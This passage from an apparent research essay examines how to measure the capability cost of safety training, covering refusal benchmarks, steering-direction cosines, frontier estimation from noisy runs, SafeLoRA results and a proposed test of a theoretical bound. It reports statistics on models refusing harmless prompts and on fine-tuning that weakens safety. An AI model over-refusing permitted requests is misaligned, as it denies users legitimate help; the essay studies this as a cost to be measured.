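The refusal benchmarks don't measure the overlap for hidden intent, because their intent labels come from the text of the request. Labeling intent from text is also imprecise. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, had GPT-4o label prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful, and agreed with 78% of its labels when they checked 100 prompts by hand.

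Zhu and colleagues' cosine of −0.13 comes closest to an input for Young's frontier, but they did not measure B or rescale the space as the theory requires. It's also uncertain whether a single safety direction exists to measure from. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions, and saw no evidence of a distinct safety subspace.

*SteerCheck* (2026) bears on Young's assumption that a gain equals a projection. It compared 960 steering directions that all changed the model by the same KL divergence but had different cosines with a reference direction. Larger cosines went with larger effects, and reversing the direction reversed the effect, as Young's formula requires, but the effects were not proportional to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.30, the formula gives 30% of the full effect, while the measured effect was about 73%. Even directions almost perpendicular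 to the reference had about 29% of the full effect. The directions came from three families that differed in other ways, so the cosine may not explain the whole pattern.

Angles between parameter changes are even harder to interpret. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction that leads back from an aligned model to its pretrained version. The cosines were about 0.006 even where correlations were significant. Those angles are close to 90 degrees, but the cosines are still far larger than the 0.00003 typical of two random directions in a billion dimensions. The cosine also depends on which parameters are counted. In one layer of a small Qwen model, it rose from 0.029 to 0.119 when the calculation included only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most.

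For steering, Wolf and colleagues measured the random side effects but not the largest effect on behaviour, so the completed bound has no numerical value either. The covariance between reward and capability would be easy to compute, but the RLHF experiments recorded the two scores separately. It is much less clear how to measure the information in a human judgment or list the possible languages a generator must choose from.

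### The shape of T(s) near zero

Even without those inputs, we can compare the shapes of the predicted curves. For angles above 90°, Young's curve is flat until s reaches B sin α and then rises steeply. For a steering vector, the loss is roughly quadratic in s.

The curve for hidden intent can also begin with a flat stretch, because refusing requests that only harmful users send loses nothing. If we instead measure the safety gain starting from the best rule that ignores harm, and let that rule refuse every request that no harmless user sends, the starting point already includes these refusals, and any further gain turns away harmless users. In the earlier example with four kinds of request, catching one more percentage point of harmful requests adds a third of a point of false refusals at first, and three points later.

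Here are three simplified curves that agree at a safety gain of 20.

| Safety gain | Loss if flat, then rising | Loss if quadratic | Loss if positive from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A single before-and-after comparison, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, can't show which curve is right, because both give a capability loss of 4 points at a safety gain of 20. A measurement at a gain of 10 would distinguish them, but only with a large test. If accuracy is 80% and the two models' errors are independent, estimating the difference with a standard error of a quarter of a point takes about 51,000 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions and exactly one of them is right on 5% of them, about 8,000 questions are enough.

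The horizontal axis has to be the safety gain and not the amount of training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied the opposite problem, harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety. They assume that the first training steps barely touch the few directions on which safety depends, but that the curvature of the task loss bends the path towards them. Movement along those directions then grows at least as the square of training time, and the damage as the square of the movement. Doubling the training therefore multiplies the damage by about 16, and early checkpoints can look as if they lose nothing. (Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but their proof covers training paths that meet these conditions, not every way to train a model.)

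*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measures the two rates relevant to the hidden-intent bound, refusals of harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. It tracks both across checkpoints, first for training on refusals alone and then for training on mixed data. The results cover only these two methods, and the best possible refusal rule could do much better than either.

Even a precisely measured curve would not show what causes the loss, because the loss near a capability maximum is quadratic whether or not the model is steered. Changing the conditions is more informative. Verifying users' credentials should reduce a loss caused by hidden intent, but not a loss on exam questions. Allowing a larger shift should remove a loss caused by an angle of 120°, but it can't help a model distinguish two users who send the same words.

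### Estimating a frontier from scattered results

Suppose several training runs start from the same model and use the same amount of computation. If run i gains Gᵢ of safety and loses Lᵢ of capability, the natural estimate of the minimum tax is

T̂(s) = min { Lᵢ : Gᵢ ≥ s }.

A line through the middle of all the points would instead describe the typical run, including the bad ones.

Taking the minimum of noisy measurements makes the estimate too low. If 20 runs all truly lose 4 points and the test has a standard error of 1 point, the smallest measured loss will average about 2.1. The experimenter should choose the best run on one set of questions and measure its loss on another. Safety should also be measured again on separate questions, because a run that only just reached the target may have been lucky. Some variation between runs is real, and a developer can keep a model that came out better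 by chance, but the budget has to include all 20 runs.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied the strength of direct preference optimization in models with 7 billion parameters. It reports differences in variance of two to three orders of magnitude and concludes that one random seed is not enough. The order of training also affected the results, and the losses from too strong a setting persisted. Experiments that compare strengths should therefore start each run from the original model instead of continuing from the previous run.

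Here is an invented set of results for one model.

| Run | Method | Relative computation | Safety gain | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal training, mild | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Refusal training, medium | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | Refusal training, strong | 1 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | Refusal training, poorer data | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | Refusal training with extra mathematics practice | 10 | 30 | 1 |

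Run 5 used ten times as much computation, so it belongs on a different frontier. Run 4 loses more than run 2 for the same gain, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The remaining runs give T(10) = 1, T(20) = 3 and T(30) = 6, so the tax seems to grow faster and faster.

Now suppose a new method, using the same computation, gains 32 points of safety and loses 0.1 points of capability. On new questions the loss is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.5, so the true loss is probably below 1.6. The estimates for T(20) and T(30) both fall to 0.6. For T(10), the new value of 0.6 is too close to the old value of 1 to call an improvement. The steep curve accurately described refusal training, but it was not a lower bound for other methods.

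*PolicyAlign* (2026) reports a similar change with real models. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 94.4% of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 81.6%, an existing method called AlphaAlign to 84.0%, and PolicyAlign's method to 88.8%. The loss was therefore 5.6 points with PolicyAlign, compared with 12.8 with ordinary fine-tuning. This lowers the estimated tax if PolicyAlign also made the model at least as safe as the other methods.

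Later methods will probably keep lowering such estimates, particularly methods outside the class that the estimates cover. For instance, a frontier for fine-tuning doesn't cover changes to pretraining data, like those Tice and colleagues made without new algorithms or architectures.

### When the scores mislead

All of this assumes that the safety score measures safety. According to Canale's summary, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training computation. Suppose a safety score rises by half a point for every point of capability gained. Extra mathematics practice that adds 4 points of capability would then add 2 points to the safety score, and the measured tax would be negative even though the model had become no safer. Canale recommends also reporting safety trends after removing the part that a capability score predicts,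 and preferring tests that separate safety from capability, such as one that distinguishes honesty from accuracy.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the safety and capability of fine-tuned models together. They used LoRA to train four chat models on tasks with checkable answers. Four LoRA settings and five passes through the data gave 20 checkpoints for each model and task. They then applied SafeLoRA, which takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version. It projects a LoRA update onto that difference if the projection would change the update enough.

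The table gives results for the most accurate LoRA and SafeLoRA checkpoints on school mathematics and on science questions. The figure for harmful answers is the percentage of 1,840 unsafe prompts for which another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answer unsafe.

| Task | Model | LoRA accuracy (%) | LoRA harmful answers (%) | SafeLoRA accuracy (%) | SafeLoRA harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
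| Mathematics | Llama 1B | 35.8 | 11.2 | 32.7 | 7.2 |
| Mathematics | Llama 8B | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 4B | 72.8 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 8B | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Science | Llama 1B | 55.4 | 10.8 | 47.4 | 8.3 |
| Science | Llama 8B | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Science | Qwen 4B | 75.3 | 14.2 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Science | Qwen 8B | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

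SafeLoRA traded accuracy for safety on Llama 1B, losing 8 points of accuracy in science. But Qwen 4B improved in both accuracy and safety on both tasks, while Qwen 8B got worse in both on science. Where SafeLoRA improved both, the LoRA model was not the most capable one obtainable, so its accuracy underestimates C*.

Choosing the safest checkpoint can produce a large apparent trade-off from a small difference in measured safety. For Llama 8B in mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gave 2.5% harmful answers and had 49.7% accuracy, while another checkpoint gave 3.2% harmful answers and had 67.8% accuracy. The safety difference is about 12 prompts and could be noise, but a frontier drawn through the two checkpoints would show an 18-point loss of accuracy in exchange for it.

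The safety judge, Llama Guard, also made mistakes. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. After LoRA training on one such task, 48.7% of Qwen 4B's answers were labelled harmful, compared with 5.8% with SafeLoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of the apparent 43-point safety gain may reflect that change. They recommend measuring coherence alongside safety.

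Even the sign of the safety gain can depend on the benchmark. After Llama 8B learned school mathematics, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and more often on another. The two sets would therefore place the same model on opposite sides of zero on a plot of T(s).

Capability scores can also be unreliable. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the prompt format moved GPT-3.5's accuracy by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks, which is more than many of the measured taxes. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Both studies are cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, the survey that recommends joint measurement instead of assuming an unavoidable loss.

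### An experiment that could refute a bound

Young writes that developers could compute each task's tax rate before alignment training, and leaves the test to future work. A fair test would fix the predictions first. For each of perhaps 20 tasks, the experimenter would estimate the gradient gᵢ of the capability score, its cosine with the safety direction, and the change expected from a shift δ:

ΔCᵢ ≈ ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos αᵢ, if δ points along the safety direction.

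The same experiment can test whether the sign of the cosine matters. If it does, and a task with a cosine of −0.3 loses 3 points, an equally sensitive task with a cosine of +0.3 should gain 3 points. Young's squared rate predicts that the second task would also lose 3. Twenty tasks are a reasonable minimum, because with three, a random guess at their order is right one time in six.

The experimenter would then train the same starting model with several methods, such as full fine-tuning, LoRA and null-space projection, at several strengths and with several random seeds. They would estimate each method's capability loss at the target safety level from the runs just below and just above that level. A method that never reaches the target would stay in the results as a failure. Canale's protocol adds two useful safeguards. It limits refusals of harmless prompts, so that refusing everything doesn't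 count as success, and it uses different attacks for training and testing. It also caps the capability loss, which would be a mistake here because that loss is the outcome being measured. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, like those in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), would make it harder to reach the safety target by refusing whole topics.

Testing the minimum loss itself requires a task on which the theory predicts a clear loss. At the 97° implied by Zhu and colleagues' cosine, the formula gives a minimum loss so small that hardly any result could contradict it. At 120°, a safety gain of 95% requires a loss of at least 0.2B. If that amounts to 3 points on the test, a single method that reliably loses less than 3 points refutes the prediction, provided it stays within B. If every method tested loses more than 3 points, the results are consistent with the prediction, but an untried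 method could still refute it.

When a prediction fails, measuring the actual shift δ after training would show whether the model moved along the safety direction. If it didn't, the method may be far from the frontier. If it did but the scores still didn't change as predicted, the straight-line approximation is inaccurate. Experimenters also have reason to repeat the angle measurements during training, because Springer and colleagues argue that directions that start perpendicular may not stay that way.

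The angles should also predict losses better than simpler measures do. *Safety for Whom?* cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who linked forgetting to the KL divergence from the base model on the relevant data. This divergence can be measured only after training, but if it predicts the losses on each task and the angles don't, developers have little reason to measure angles.

For hidden intent, an experiment can refute an estimate of the overlap but not the inequality itself, which is proved for every refusal rule. Researchers could ask shopkeepers and people convicted of shoplifting what they would type, and estimate how often the two groups send equivalent requests. If they estimate a total variation distance of 0.7, the two error rates of any refusal rule should add up to at least 30% on new requests from the same groups. A rule whose error rates reliably add up to 20% would show that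 the requests differ in ways the researchers had missed.
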